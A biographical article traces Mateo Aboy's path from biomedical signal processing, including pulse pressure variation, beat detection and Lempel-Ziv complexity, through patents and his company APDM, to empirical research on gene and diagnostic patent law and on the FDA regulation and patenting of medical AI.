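# Mateo Aboy: from biomedical engineering to the law of AI and medical devices

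## Engineering training, signal-processing research and a sensor company (1999 to about 2013)

Mateo Aboy is an engineer, inventor and legal scholar who directs research in technology and law at the University of Cambridge. He began in biomedical signal processing, which extracts clinically useful information from recorded body signals such as blood pressure or the electrocardiogram, and later registered as a US patent practitioner. He designed and patented medical devices before he studied how the law treats them.

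### Portland, Vigo and a children's intensive care unit

According to his 2008 curriculum vitae, Aboy started work at Portland State University, Oregon, in September 1999 as a computer and network technician. He earned bachelor's degrees there in electrical engineering and physics, both in 2002, and then a master's in electrical and computer engineering. Over the same period he studied at the University of Vigo in Spain, where he earned an engineer's degree in telecommunications in 2003 and a doctorate in 2005, with a biomedical dissertation.

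From 2000 to 2005 Aboy held the grant-funded post that shaped his research, as the signal-processing engineer of the Complex Systems Laboratory, which was attached to the intensive care unit of Doernbecher Children's Hospital in Portland. Brahm Goldstein, a specialist in paediatric critical care, had founded the laboratory in 1998. He provided the patients, the recordings and much of the money, including a $319,882 grant from the Thrasher Research Fund to model brain pressure in children with head injuries. James McNames, an electrical engineer with a Stanford doctorate, contributed the statistical expertise. McNames had set up the Biomedical Signal Processing Laboratory at Portland State in 2000, and Aboy joined it that September.

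Two of Aboy's collaborators came from Spain. Roberto Hornero of the University of Valladolid worked on measures of irregularity and complexity, which he applied well beyond intensive care. *Variability, Regularity, and Complexity of Time Series* (Hornero, Abásolo and colleagues, 2006) used three such measures to compare time series generated by 20 patients with schizophrenia and 20 matched controls. David Cuesta-Frau contributed pattern matching, automatic sorting of heartbeats by shape, and portable recording hardware. Aboy also worked with researchers at Vigo on blood-pressure drugs, and together they devised an index that scores a treatment by how much, how long and how evenly it lowers blood pressure.

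By 2005 Aboy was an assistant professor at the Oregon Institute of Technology (Oregon Tech), where he ran the electrical engineering programme from 2006 and became associate professor in 2008. Oregon Tech's staff page lists him as a tenured full professor, and the list of honours on his own website includes the institute's faculty achievement award for 2010. In 2005 he also founded Simplex, a consulting firm that searched earlier publications for clients and helped them prepare patent applications. He took courses in intellectual property law at Berkeley in 2007.

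### Pulse pressure variation

A doctor treating a patient with failing circulation has to decide whether to give intravenous fluid. Extra fluid helps if the heart will pump more when it fills more; otherwise it only adds to the load. If the patient is on a mechanical ventilator, the machine's breaths provide a test. Each breath changes the pressure in the chest and therefore the amount of blood returning to the heart. If the heart's output depends strongly on filling, the pulse pressure (the difference between the highest and lowest arterial pressure within one heartbeat) varies visibly with the breath.

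Pulse pressure variation, or PPV, expresses that swing as a percentage of the average:

PPV = 100 × (PPmax − PPmin) / [(PPmax + PPmin)/2]

PPmax and PPmin are the largest and smallest pulse pressures within a single breath. If they are 48 and 40 mmHg, PPV is the difference, 8, divided by the average, 44, or about 18%, which suggests giving fluid. If they are 44 and 42 mmHg, PPV is under 5%, and fluid would probably do little.

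The arithmetic is easy, but it requires knowing where each breath starts and stops. The standard method often needed a second recording, of airway pressure, to find these points. *Pulse Pressure Variation Estimation Based on Rank-Order Filters*, a conference paper by Aboy, McNames and colleagues, described an early version of a method that did not need this recording and reported preliminary results on synthetic signals. A year later, *A novel algorithm to estimate the pulse pressure variation index ΔPP* (Aboy, McNames and colleagues, 2004) presented the full method, which estimated the index continuously from arterial pressure alone.

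The program marks the low point before every pulse and the peak after it. It then draws a smooth curve through the peaks and another through the low points, using a kernel smoother, which is a moving average that gives nearby points the most weight. The gap between the two curves is a continuous estimate of pulse pressure. Because the ventilator makes that gap widen and narrow, the gap is also a record of breathing. The formula uses the gap's largest and smallest values over a breath.

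Aboy, Crespo and Austin (2009) report in *An Enhanced Automatic Algorithm for Estimation of Respiratory Variations* that Philips Medical Systems adopted the algorithm for its IntelliVue MP70 bedside monitors. They also describe the main clinical test, in which Cannesson and colleagues compared the automatic figure with manual calculation on 200 pairs of readings. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The bias is small, but the scatter is considerable given that the threshold for giving fluid is only 10 to 12%. If the differences follow a bell curve, one reading in twenty will differ from the manual value by more than about six or seven points.

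The automatic index predicted which patients would respond to fluid with a sensitivity of 82% (the share of responders it caught) and a specificity of 88% (the share of non-responders it correctly ruled out). Manual calculation reached 88% and 100%. There were 17 responders, so the difference in sensitivity is a single patient. Cannesson later wrote a review of the index with Aboy, but there is no indication that they were collaborating at the time of the test.

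The 2004 algorithm could fail when blood pressure changed abruptly, a weakness that mattered at the bedside. The 2009 version adds a filter that compares each new reading with the running estimate. If the reading is within one point of the estimate, the filter accepts it in full. If the difference is between one and 25 points, the estimate moves halfway towards the reading. Beyond 25 points, the filter discards the reading, on the assumption that PPV cannot change that much from one breath to the next.

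To test this, Aboy and colleagues used more than 40 hours of recordings from 18 anaesthetised pigs that bled severely from a liver injury and then received fluid. Experts calculated PPV by hand at five moments in each animal. The new algorithm's absolute errors across all the animals totalled 555 points, or roughly 6 per reading, compared with 2,083 points, or roughly 23 per reading, for PiCCO, a commercial monitor. PiCCO did well before the injury and after resuscitation but poorly in between. The result is strong for the hard case, but the designers ran the comparison themselves and did not compare the new version with the Philips monitor.

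McNames and Aboy (2008), in *Statistical Modeling of Cardiovascular Signals and Parameter Estimation*, built a single statistical model that tracks heart rate, breathing rate and PPV together. The 2004 algorithm had a second restriction, which took longer to remove: it was accurate only for patients on a ventilator, as Kim, Noor and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *A Novel Particle Filtering Method for Estimation of Pulse Pressure Variation*. Their replacement, developed in a paper co-written by Aboy and McNames, handles spontaneous breathing, and they report that it agrees with manual values to within 4%. Better software cannot remove the limits of PPV itself, which misleads when the ventilator delivers small breaths and can give false alarms when airway pressure is high.

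### Finding the beats

All of this requires a program that can find heartbeats in a pressure signal. By the early 2000s, researchers had published many methods for the electrocardiogram, whose sharp spikes are easy to pick out, but very few for pressure waves, which are rounder. Device companies had such programs but kept them private. Aboy, McNames and colleagues published theirs in full, with pseudocode, in *An Automatic Beat Detection Algorithm for Pressure Signals* (2005).

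The detector first estimates the heart rate from the signal's frequency spectrum and uses it to tune two further filters. It then finds peaks above the 60th percentile of height within a ten-second window and, separately, the points where the signal rises most steeply. It keeps only the peaks that come directly after one of these steep rises, which removes the secondary bumps that can be taller than the true peak when brain pressure is high. Finally, it checks the intervals between beats. If two beats are less than 0.75 times the median interval apart, it deletes one, and if the gap exceeds 1.75 times the median, it searches for a missed beat.

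In a test on 42,539 beats, the detector found 99.36% of those an expert had marked, and 98.43% of its detections were real beats. (The paper's conclusion gives the second figure as 99.43%, apparently by mistake, since the abstract and results section both give 98.43%.) A detection counted if it fell within 16 milliseconds of the expert's mark. The beats came from six one-hour recordings, one per child, which the team drew at random from 210 patients with head injury, sepsis or heart conditions. The team ran the test once, on patients whose data it had not used to design the detector, and included the stretches with severe interference.

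Six children is still a small sample, and the timing rules assume a heart without serious rhythm disturbance. The experts' initials also match those of two of the paper's authors. The two experts disagreed over one corrupted stretch, and Aboy and colleagues wrote in a caption that the second expert, "JM", "needs more training". They made their annotated recordings public, and warned that developers who tune a program on a public dataset will get overly favorable results when they test it on the same data.

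### Lempel-Ziv complexity

In his work with Hornero, Aboy instead studied whether the overall irregularity of a signal carries clinical information. One of their tools was Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure of the randomness of finite sequences that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced in 1976. It also underlies much of lossless data compression.

The method first turns the signal into 0s and 1s, writing 1 wherever a sample reaches the median and 0 where it falls below. It then reads the string from left to right and cuts it each time the current stretch is one that has not occurred before. Take the string 0001101001000101. It splits into

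0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

The first 0 is new. The next 0 is not, and neither is 00, but 001 is, so the second cut comes after it. The rest of the string is divided the same way. The last piece, 101, has occurred earlier, but by convention whatever remains at the end of the string counts as one more piece, so c = 6.

Longer strings contain more patterns, so the measure divides c by n/log2(n), where n is the length. Here n is 16 and its base-2 logarithm is 4, so the divisor is 4 and the normalised value is 6/4, or 1.5. This value exceeds 1 because the example is so short. For long recordings, values range from near 0 for a perfectly regular signal to about 1 for pure noise.

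Researchers had applied Lempel-Ziv complexity to brain waves, heart rhythms and DNA, usually reporting that it rose or fell in some disease. In *Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure*, Aboy, Hornero and colleagues (2006) tested which signal properties affect it, using seven experiments on artificial signals. White noise scored about 1 however loud it was. When they narrowed the range of frequencies in the noise, the score dropped to about 0.8 and then 0.5. In nearly periodic signals, which resemble a pulse, the score rose as the rhythm became less steady. Strictly periodic signals scored about 0.05, and pressure signals from patients typically score between 0.05 and 0.3.

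They concluded that Lempel-Ziv complexity mostly measures a signal's bandwidth. In a blood-pressure or brain-pressure recording, it mostly reflects how variable the heart rate and breathing are. Anyone who reports a change in Lempel-Ziv complexity should therefore check whether heart-rate variability explains it.

Three of the paper's side findings have not held up as general statements. The paper reported that the measure is unaffected by the number of harmonics (the faster components that give a periodic wave its shape) or by changes in amplitude, and that it rises with frequency. Balasubramanian, Prabhu and Nagaraj (2013), in *Comment on ‘Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure’*, pointed out that the test signals for the first two findings produced the same string of 0s and 1s as the plain signals, so the score could not have changed. With a redesigned signal, the score rose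 as they added harmonics. It rose with frequency only between 0.1 and 1 Hz, and showed no trend from 5 to 50 Hz. The critics are right. A harmonic affects the score only if it makes the wave cross the threshold at new moments. Their objections do not affect the main result, on bandwidth.

That result bears directly on the group's own clinical claim. After a head injury, pressure inside the skull can rise suddenly and starve the brain of blood. Hornero, Aboy and Abásolo (2007), in *Analysis of intracranial pressure during acute intracranial hypertension using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, studied 12 such episodes in seven patients at Doernbecher. Average complexity fell from 0.20 before the episode to 0.16 during it, a 19.5% drop that was statistically significant when they compared patient averages. Their earlier work had found a 25% fall in approximate entropy, a measure of how often similar stretches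 of signal stay similar.

Hornero and colleagues speculate that the brain's regulation of its own blood flow breaks down in these episodes and that the signal loses complexity as a result. They also allow that the cause may simply be a fall in heart-rate variability. In two further episodes, in which the brain-pressure sensor had saturated, the signal from a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin, also lost complexity. They see "tremendous significance" in this because it might let doctors detect dangerous brain pressure without opening the skull. Two recordings are too few to support so strong a claim, and Hornero and colleagues themselves call for a larger study.

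### APDM and the patents

In 2007 Aboy co-founded APDM, an Oregon company named after the initials of its first product, an ambulatory Parkinson's disease monitor. He was executive vice president and chief financial officer, and his CV lists his duties as strategy and managing intellectual property. Parkinson's disease suited the engineers' methods because its typical tremor is a rhythmic movement of about four to six cycles a second, which spectral analysis detects well. Symptoms also vary through the day, so doctors can miss them during a short clinic visit. The founders hoped a portable device would help doctors adjust treatment and diagnose the disease earlier.

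The devices were worn on the body and used inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. In *Research Summary*, Aboy describes the company as a way to commercialise part of the research and its business as quantifying human movement, a wider aim than the original monitor. Publications continued alongside the products, including a 2010 paper by Aboy, McNames and others on continuously monitoring tremor in patients' homes and a 2019 paper on detecting tremor during daily activities.

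ERT, a supplier of clinical-trial technology that now operates as Clario, later acquired APDM. Aboy's profile at Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, *Prof. Mateo Aboy*, records the acquisition but gives no date or price.

The patents grew out of the same projects. In 2007 and 2008 Aboy and various co-inventors filed several US provisional applications, which secure a filing date for a year while the inventor prepares a full application. One of them, filed with McNames, covered the analysis and modelling of cardiovascular signals, and a patent with the same title followed (US 8,057,398). Aboy is also a named inventor on patents for judging whether a patient will respond to fluid (US 8,298,151 and 8,529,458), detecting sleep apnoea from oxygen recordings (US 8,862,195) and continuously monitoring movement disorders (US 8,920,345).

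Sources count Aboy's patents differently. The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences credits him with over 20 and lists a selection of twelve, but it gives the same number, US 8,647,287, for two different inventions, so at least one entry must be wrong. Aboy's own figure of more than 45 includes published applications as well as granted patents, and it can count one invention several times.

In 2013 he, McNames, Cristina Crespo of Oregon Tech and others also published two reviews of other people's patents. One covered recent patents on wearable movement sensors, and the other covered patents on measuring tremor, which was APDM's own field.

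## The move into patent law, Cambridge and Copenhagen (about 2013 to 2022)

Aboy's reviews of sensor and tremor patents began a series. Between 2013 and 2016, he and Cristina Crespo, with various co-authors, also reviewed recent patents on flexible solar cells, carbon-nanotube electrodes, fuel cells that run on digester gas, and wireless heating controls. These subjects had little to do with medicine. The reviews involved collecting, sorting and comparing patents, and Aboy soon used the same approach to study the effects of court rulings.

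### From patent agent to doctor of laws

By then Aboy had worked with patents for years, through the Berkeley courses of 2007, the Simplex consultancy and APDM's own applications. He also lists himself as a registered patent agent, a status the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gives to people with a technical background who pass its examination. An agent can draft applications and argue for them before the office, but cannot litigate. The "Bar Admission" in his profile by Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences (LML) refers to the USPTO's register, not a state bar. According to the profile, he has taken numerous applications through the office, mainly for medical devices and computer-implemented inventions.

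Aboy earned his law doctorate at the University of Salamanca, with highest honours and a prize for outstanding doctoral work. He did the research during a three-year residency at LML and Harvard Law School. His thesis committee members were Timo Minssen (University of Copenhagen), the patent scholar Jacob Sherkow (Harvard, according to the CV) and Martín Aresti (Salamanca). Minssen and Sherkow have both written papers with Aboy. Neither the CV nor the Cambridge profile gives the title or date of the thesis, or the year Cambridge first appointed him. His first paper with the Cambridge group appeared in November 2016, so he was working with the group by then.

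He also took a Cambridge revision programme covering contract, trusts, tort, property, public and EU law, and earned professional certificates in licensing, privacy and information security. One certificate qualifies him as a lead auditor of quality management systems for medical devices. These systems are the documented procedures a manufacturer uses to design, test, monitor and correct its products.

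The Faculty of Law launched LML in 2015, and Kathleen Liddell directs it. The gene-patent work began under a three-year project on intellectual property in genomic medicine, funded by the Philomathia Social Sciences Research Programme. LML reported that the project ended when the group's third paper was accepted.

### Mayo, Myriad and Vanda

Patent eligibility is the rule on which kinds of subject matter can be patented, regardless of whether a particular invention is new or inventive. US courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. For decades, these exclusions rarely stopped anyone from getting or keeping a patent. As Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024) recount in *Sorry you asked?*, four Supreme Court decisions between 2010 and 2014 made the exclusions a serious obstacle, and two of those decisions dealt directly with medical tests.

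*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) concerned thiopurines, drugs for autoimmune disease that patients break down at different rates. The patent covered giving the drug, measuring one of its breakdown products in the blood, and taking a level below one threshold as a sign to raise the dose and a level above another as a sign to lower it. The Court held that the link between the level and the drug's effect is a law of nature. Doctors already performed the remaining steps, so those steps did not make the claim eligible for a patent.

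Myriad Genetics had patented the isolated DNA of BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Court held that DNA with a sequence found in nature is a product of nature even when isolated. But it allowed claims to complementary DNA (cDNA), which laboratories make from a cell's messenger RNA and which lacks the non-coding stretches of the natural gene.

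Cook-Deegan and colleagues think the reasoning in *Myriad* is incoherent. The Court rejected natural sequences because of the information they carry, yet accepted cDNA because its chemical structure differs. Lawyers cannot tell whether information or chemical structure will decide the next case. If the test is whether something is found in nature, antibiotics and hormones could be unpatentable too.

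Lower courts then applied *Mayo* strictly. In 2015 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, struck down a patent on detecting fetal abnormalities from DNA in the mother's blood, although the method was a major advance. A UK court later upheld the European patent on such testing, as Liddicoat, Liddell and colleagues (2019) note in *Continental drift?*, a survey Aboy co-wrote. European law allows patents on isolated DNA and on genetic tests that use conventional techniques.

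*Vanda v. West-Ward* (April 2018) gave US applicants a way round *Mayo*. Vanda's patent covered a method of treating schizophrenia with the drug iloperidone, in which doctors test patients for a gene variant that slows the drug's breakdown and give a lower dose to those who have it. The Federal Circuit upheld the patent by two votes to one. According to ARE's *Patent Law Alert*, a law firm's newsletter, the court held that claims to a specified treatment that follows a specified diagnosis are patentable. Vanda's claim differs narrowly from the one in *Mayo*, in which Prometheus had claimed a way of learning that a dose might be wrong but not the step of giving the right one.

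### Reading the patent office's files

A US patent application usually goes through several rounds. The examiner sends a letter, called an office action, that rejects or allows each claim and states the legal ground. The applicant then argues against the rejection, rewrites the claim or gives up. Most of this correspondence becomes public, so a researcher can find the claims that examiners rejected under a particular ruling and see which words the applicant changed before the examiner allowed them. Aboy had practised on the applicant's side.

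The Cambridge group published six papers in *Nature Biotechnology* on the rulings and their effects. (LML's announcement of the last calls it the fifth but lists five earlier ones.) Aboy, Liddell and colleagues (2016) began with a patent landscape, a systematic count and classification of the patents in a field. Three years after the ruling, *Myriad's Impact on Gene Patents* examined whether the decision had been significant or just one more in a confused body of law.

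The 2017 paper *After Myriad, what makes a gene patent claim 'markedly different' from nature?* examined the wording of patent claims, whereas earlier work had counted patents. Courts use "markedly different" to describe a product that differs enough from its natural source to be eligible for a patent. The group identified the kinds of amendment that had made rejected claims on isolated genes acceptable. Liddicoat and colleagues cite the study as support that DNA engineered in a laboratory, including complementary and recombinant DNA, is still eligible in the United States. *Myriad* therefore ended one type of gene claim, but applicants could still pursue others by redrafting.

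In *Was the Myriad decision a 'surgical strike' on isolated DNA patents*, Aboy, Crespo, Liddell and colleagues (2018) examined whether the ruling also affected patent applications for other products derived from nature. Given the worry about antibiotics and hormones, this question matters more to drug companies than the one about genes, because their products are often natural molecules or close copies of them.

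In an early study of diagnostics, Bernard Chao and Amy Mapes examined office actions, the patent office's letters to applicants, on applications in personalised medicine, which aims to fit treatment to the individual patient. The share of letters that included a rejection for ineligible subject matter rose from 15.9% before *Mayo* to 86.4% afterwards, according to *Tracking the Mayo Effect* (2016) on the patent-law blog Filewrapper. The rise is too large to be an accident of sampling, but it comes from a field in which nearly every invention depends on a natural correlation. Counting letters also gives extra weight to applications that receive the same objection several times, and applicants may still overcome a rejection.

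Aboy, Crespo and colleagues (2019) took a broader approach in *Mayo's impact on patent applications related to biotechnology, diagnostics and personalized medicine*. They designed a method to trace the ruling's effect, six years after the decision, across all of Technology Center 1600, the USPTO division that examines biotechnology and organic chemistry. Studying the whole division provides a better baseline than studying one hand-picked field. It can show whether *Mayo* rejections spread to neighbouring subjects or stayed within diagnostics, and avoids having to decide in advance which applications count as personalised medicine.

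In the last paper, *One year after Vanda, are diagnostics patents transforming into methods of treatment*, Aboy, Crespo and colleagues (2020) examined how often arguments and amendments that relied on *Vanda* succeeded, and how applicants rewrote their claims. For example, "a method of detecting variant X" becomes "a method of treating a patient by testing for variant X and giving drug Y to those who carry it". One year is a short window, however, because examination commonly takes two years or more. Most of the applications the study could capture were already pending when the court ruled, so applicants had not drafted them with *Vanda* in mind.

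In a separate 2019 paper, Aboy, Minssen, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and others compared US and European case law for precision medicine. The paper covered biomarkers, diagnostic methods, and a third group made up of algorithms, big data and artificial intelligence. Aboy's later patent map of medical machine learning developed from that third group.

### What a patent count cannot show

LML calls this work "evidence-based IP research", and Aboy, Druedahl and Minssen used the phrase as the title of a 2023 handbook chapter. Lawyers had argued about *Myriad* and *Mayo* largely from principle and anecdote, but researchers can check some of their claims against the patent office's files. The files record only what applicants asked for and what examiners allowed, so they omit tests that companies kept secret or never developed.

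An allowed patent may also be worth much less than the one the applicant first wanted, although a table of outcomes would count either as one granted patent. A claim rewritten in the *Vanda* style covers testing followed by treatment. A rival laboratory that only runs the test does not carry out the treatment, so the owner will find it harder to sue than under a claim to the test itself.

Cook-Deegan and colleagues use market data to examine whether the rulings damaged innovation, and find no overall shortage of new diagnostics. The US company Concert Genetics counted over 74,000 genetic tests on the market in 2018 and, later, 175,000. The number of panels that test three or more genes including BRCA1 and BRCA2 grew more than tenfold between January 2014 and March 2018. Other studies report that venture capital for molecular diagnostics fell relative to other sectors and that small firms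 patented less. But the cost of sequencing dropped 10,000-fold while testing was being transformed, insurers changed how they paid for tests, regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration remained possible, and the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos frightened investors. Counts of tests or patents cannot separate the effects of these factors from those of the rulings. The growth in BRCA panels is the best evidence that *Myriad* itself mattered, because the patents had kept other US laboratories from offering BRCA testing.

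In 2017, Liddicoat and colleagues examined how patents affect genetic testing laboratories in Europe. Their survey reached an estimated 806 laboratories, of which 158 completed it. Fifteen per cent of those that answered the question had chosen not to perform a test because of a patent, up from 7% in a 2008 survey that co-authors Liddell and Michael Hopkins had helped to run. Among non-profit laboratories alone, the share rose from 4% to 14%, so the arrival of more commercial laboratories cannot explain that increase.

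However, the numbers are small. The 15% is 26 laboratories, and the overall rise of eight percentage points has a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus seven points. Four in five of the laboratories reached did not finish the survey, and those with patent trouble may have been keener to answer. Most of the complaints concerned either FLT3, a gene used in leukaemia testing, or prenatal testing from the mother's blood. Patent owners had contacted only 21 laboratories about alleged infringement. Among the laboratories that answered the questions about both contact and avoidance, nearly half of those that avoided a test had done so without being contacted.

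The survey does not show that patients went without tests, because if one laboratory drops a test, another may offer it, or doctors may have a good alternative. Liddicoat and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend against copying US law in Europe, partly because a ruling like *Mayo* would create uncertainty for people developing new tests. They ask instead for monitoring and better legal support for public laboratories. The team, which includes a patent agent, argues that many granted patents are of doubtful validity and that good advice would help laboratories to ignore patents "more strategically". Members of the same team also published a two-page *Reply to C.D. Richter* in the same journal in 2020, according to LML's publication list.

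Cook-Deegan and colleagues do not address the survey's recommendation, but their emphasis differs. They accept that *Mayo* and *Myriad* left the law uncertain, yet they regard the spread of multi-gene testing as arguably a major innovation in itself. They also doubt that a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 to restore eligibility would help diagnostics, because courts might strike down the same patents on other grounds, such as obviousness. Both positions can be right, since reversing a disruptive ruling after an industry has adapted to it is a different decision from adopting it in a system that has managed without it.

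### CeBIL and the Novo Nordisk Foundation

Most of the papers came from a small, stable group. Crespo moved with Aboy from engineering into law and is a research scholar at LML. Johnathon Liddicoat, who led the laboratory survey, later took a post at King's College London and has kept publishing with the group. Minssen, LML's main link to Copenhagen, leads CeBIL, the university's centre for bioscience innovation law. Cohen, a specialist in health law and bioethics at Harvard, is a regular co-author.

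By 2018 LML was contributing its empirical patent studies to CeBIL's research programme, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation funded through the University of Copenhagen. A second award was announced in September 2023 to expand CeBIL into Inter-CeBIL, an international programme linking Copenhagen, Cambridge and Harvard. The award runs from October 2023 to September 2028 and totals more than 50 million Danish kroner (about £6 million) for the whole consortium, according to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *Annual Report 2023-2024*. The award covers medical computing, AI, quantum technologies, pandemic preparedness, antimicrobial resistance, and sustainable innovation and biosolutions. Isaac Weldon, LML's senior research associate, left for an assistant professorship at CeBIL in 2024.

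The foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose business depends on patents. In their *Mayo* study, Aboy and colleagues describe the funded programme as "scientifically independent" and declare no competing interests, but they do not explain in the acknowledgement what protects that independence. A conflict of interest looks remote for research on US gene patents, since Novo Nordisk sells medicines, not genetic tests. The group's work on new uses for known drugs is closer to the company's interests.

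### Repurposed drugs and health data

Drug repurposing means finding a new medical use for an existing medicine. It can be cheaper than developing a new molecule, but once the original patent has expired, a company can pay for the trials and pharmacists may still dispense a rival's generic version for the new use. In 2021, Aboy, Liddell and colleagues mapped European patents on such uses, and in 2022 they examined the protection these patents give. Liddicoat, Aboy and others studied the "+1" rule, under which the EU can grant an extra year of market protection for an important new use. They then studied policy options for generic drugs. Data transfers became a second line of work in 2020. That July, in the *Schrems II* case, the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which many companies sent personal data to the United States. Minssen, Aboy and colleagues had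 published a guide to Privacy Shield for the drug industry earlier that year, and their account of its collapse appeared in the same journal two issues later. With Laura Bradford and Liddell, Aboy proposed a way for the United States to meet the EU's standard of "adequate" protection for health data alone, without waiting for a general privacy law. The three also analysed standard contractual clauses, the ready-made contract terms that many hospitals and companies then had to rely on. The EU approved a successor to Privacy Shield in 2023, which eased the immediate problem for the US companies that join it.

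## Medical AI and its regulators in the United States and Europe (2020 to 2026)

Developers also use health data to train medical software, and in 2020 Aboy began to write about how regulators should judge that software. Medical machine learning programs find patterns in medical data and use them to guide clinical decisions. A drug stays the same after approval, but a program that keeps learning may behave differently a year later. Babic, Gerke and colleagues pointed out in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) that a regulator can either authorise only the version it examined or let the program adapt. A locked program may lose accuracy as scanners and patients change, while an adapting one may pick up errors that nobody has tested for.

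Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, who had co-written that article, then joined Timo Minssen, Aboy and Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan to write *Regulatory responses to medical machine learning* (2020). They compared the US and European rules and described problems that neither system had settled. One is contextual bias, where a program trained in a well-equipped hospital may recommend care that a rural clinic cannot give. Another is trade secrecy, which can keep outsiders from checking how a program reaches its results. In its summary of the paper, LML mentions the need for rules that keep marketed devices safe and effective, and for policies tailored to low- and middle-income countries. The paper surveys problems more than it sets out a detailed scheme. The same month, Gerke, Babic and colleagues made a more specific proposal in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial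 intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020), that regulators should assess the program together with the people and procedures around it.

Three years later, Mashar, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care*, still described the algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved as "practically locked". Both jurisdictions now have rules that fall between locking an algorithm and letting it change freely. A US law of December 2022 lets a maker submit a plan for future changes and have the FDA clear it along with the device, and Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act treats pre-planned changes similarly.

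### Who patents medical AI

The rulings in *Mayo* and *Myriad*, and in *Alice*, a 2014 decision on software, had led many scholars, Price among them, to doubt that inventors could get strong patents on medical AI. In *Mapping the patent landscape of medical machine learning* (2023), Aboy, Price and Raker tested this by searching US and European patent office records for applications and grants whose claims cover medical machine learning. They then sorted the results by owner, type of claim, medical purpose and input signal. Searching the claims matters because a patent's description can mention AI even when the invention doesn't depend on it.

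Liddell, Aboy and Mitchell found 3,479 patents granted between 2001 and 2021. Their summary for policymakers, *What do patents tell us*, reports that annual applications rose from about 250 in 2013 to over 2,500 in 2021. Siemens held the most patents, followed by Philips. Despite the American rulings, applicants used the US patent office far more than the European one. The American Hospital Association's *Analyzing AI's Explosive Growth and Where Patents Are Concentrated* lists GE, IBM, Microsoft and Google among the other large owners, and three US universities in the top 20.

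The patent counts show that the rulings did not stop the patent office from granting patents on medical AI. They are weaker evidence on whether patents encourage invention. Aboy and colleagues reason that if a range of inventors obtains more and more patents, the patents probably provide some incentive. But applications would also rise if companies filed out of habit in a field that was growing for other reasons.

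By purpose, detection and classification made up 36% of the patents, measurement and analysis 27%, and improvements to tools and devices 26%. Diagnosis accounted for only about 5%, even on a broad definition. Liddell and her co-authors conclude that radical effects on medical decisions were still some way off. The low share for diagnosis may also reflect patent law. Diagnostic claims are the most exposed to *Mayo*, and European law bars patents on diagnostic methods practised on the body, so attorneys have good reason to describe a diagnostic program as one that classifies images. The data also stop in 2021, before large language models reached medicine.

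The ranking also depends on which patent offices are counted. Siemens leads in the United States and Europe but not worldwide. Benjamens, Dhunnoo and colleagues (2023) counted patents across five offices in *Forecasting Artificial Intelligence Trends in Health Care* and found that the Chinese company Ping An came first.

### The FDA's 510(k) and De Novo routes

A patent owner can exclude others but still needs a regulator's permission to sell a device. Most US devices get it through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in their technological characteristics must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. About 99% of the more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has allowed onto the market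 since 1976 came through this route.

The 510(k) route works badly for anything new. A device without a predicate used to fall automatically into Class III, the high-risk class, however harmless it was, and its maker then needed full premarket approval. This gave makers a reason to play down what was new about their devices. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for new types of low- and moderate-risk device. At first makers could use De Novo only after a failed 510(k) submission, but since 2012 they have been able to apply directly.

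Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024), in *Beyond the 510(k)*, collected every De Novo case from 1997 to August 2023, 374 in all. Their comparison of the three routes shows what a new type of device costs in time:

| Route | Typical use | Mean review time | Devices a year since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalent to a device on sale | 150 days | 2,929 |
| De Novo | New type, low or moderate risk | 338 days | 26 |
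| Premarket approval | High risk | 399 days | 34 |

Of the cases since 2017, 97% were direct applications and 16% concerned software that is itself a medical device. Aboy and colleagues call their 374 cases "requests", but also describe them as the devices that came to market by this route, and nearly all of them produced a new device category. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports 252 De Novo clearances up to 2019, which is consistent with the 374 cases being cleared devices. The study therefore cannot show how often the FDA turns applicants down. It also gives two different peaks, 40 requests in 2017 and 44 in 2018.

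A device that succeeds in De Novo review becomes the first predicate in its category, so rivals can use the faster 510(k) route and may not need clinical data of their own. The first company has paid for the evidence but, unlike the maker of a new drug, gets no period during which rivals are barred from relying on it. A sensible company might therefore wait for another to go first.

The first company can, however, influence the "special controls", the conditions that the FDA sets for every later device in the category. The paper's main example is Apple's electrocardiogram app for its watch. Earlier such devices were available only on prescription, and Apple wanted to sell to anyone, so it had no predicate. Apple tested the app on 602 people at five sites, aiming to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The FDA decided in 28 days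 and then required clinical testing for later devices in the category. Of the five later clearances that relied on Apple's device, three went to Apple itself, one to Samsung and one to Fitbit.

Patents can strengthen the first company's position further, as Sherkow and Aboy had argued in *The FDA De Novo Medical Device Pathway, Patents, and Anticompetition* (2020). The first company might patent a core feature of its device and persuade the FDA to tie the category's performance standards to that feature. A rival would then have to tell the FDA that its own device has the same technological characteristics, which comes close to admitting infringement. If it said that its device works differently, it might fail the equivalence test. This makes it harder for rivals to follow and gives a company with such patents a strong reason to go first.

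The logic is sound, but neither the Apple case nor the figures show that a company has blocked a rival in this way. The FDA's test for equivalence is also looser than the test for infringement, which depends on the exact wording of a patent claim. Aboy, Crespo and Stern note that software patents are harder to enforce. For machine learning they point to a different barrier, because the company with the largest dataset could get the FDA to set an accuracy standard that newcomers cannot reach.

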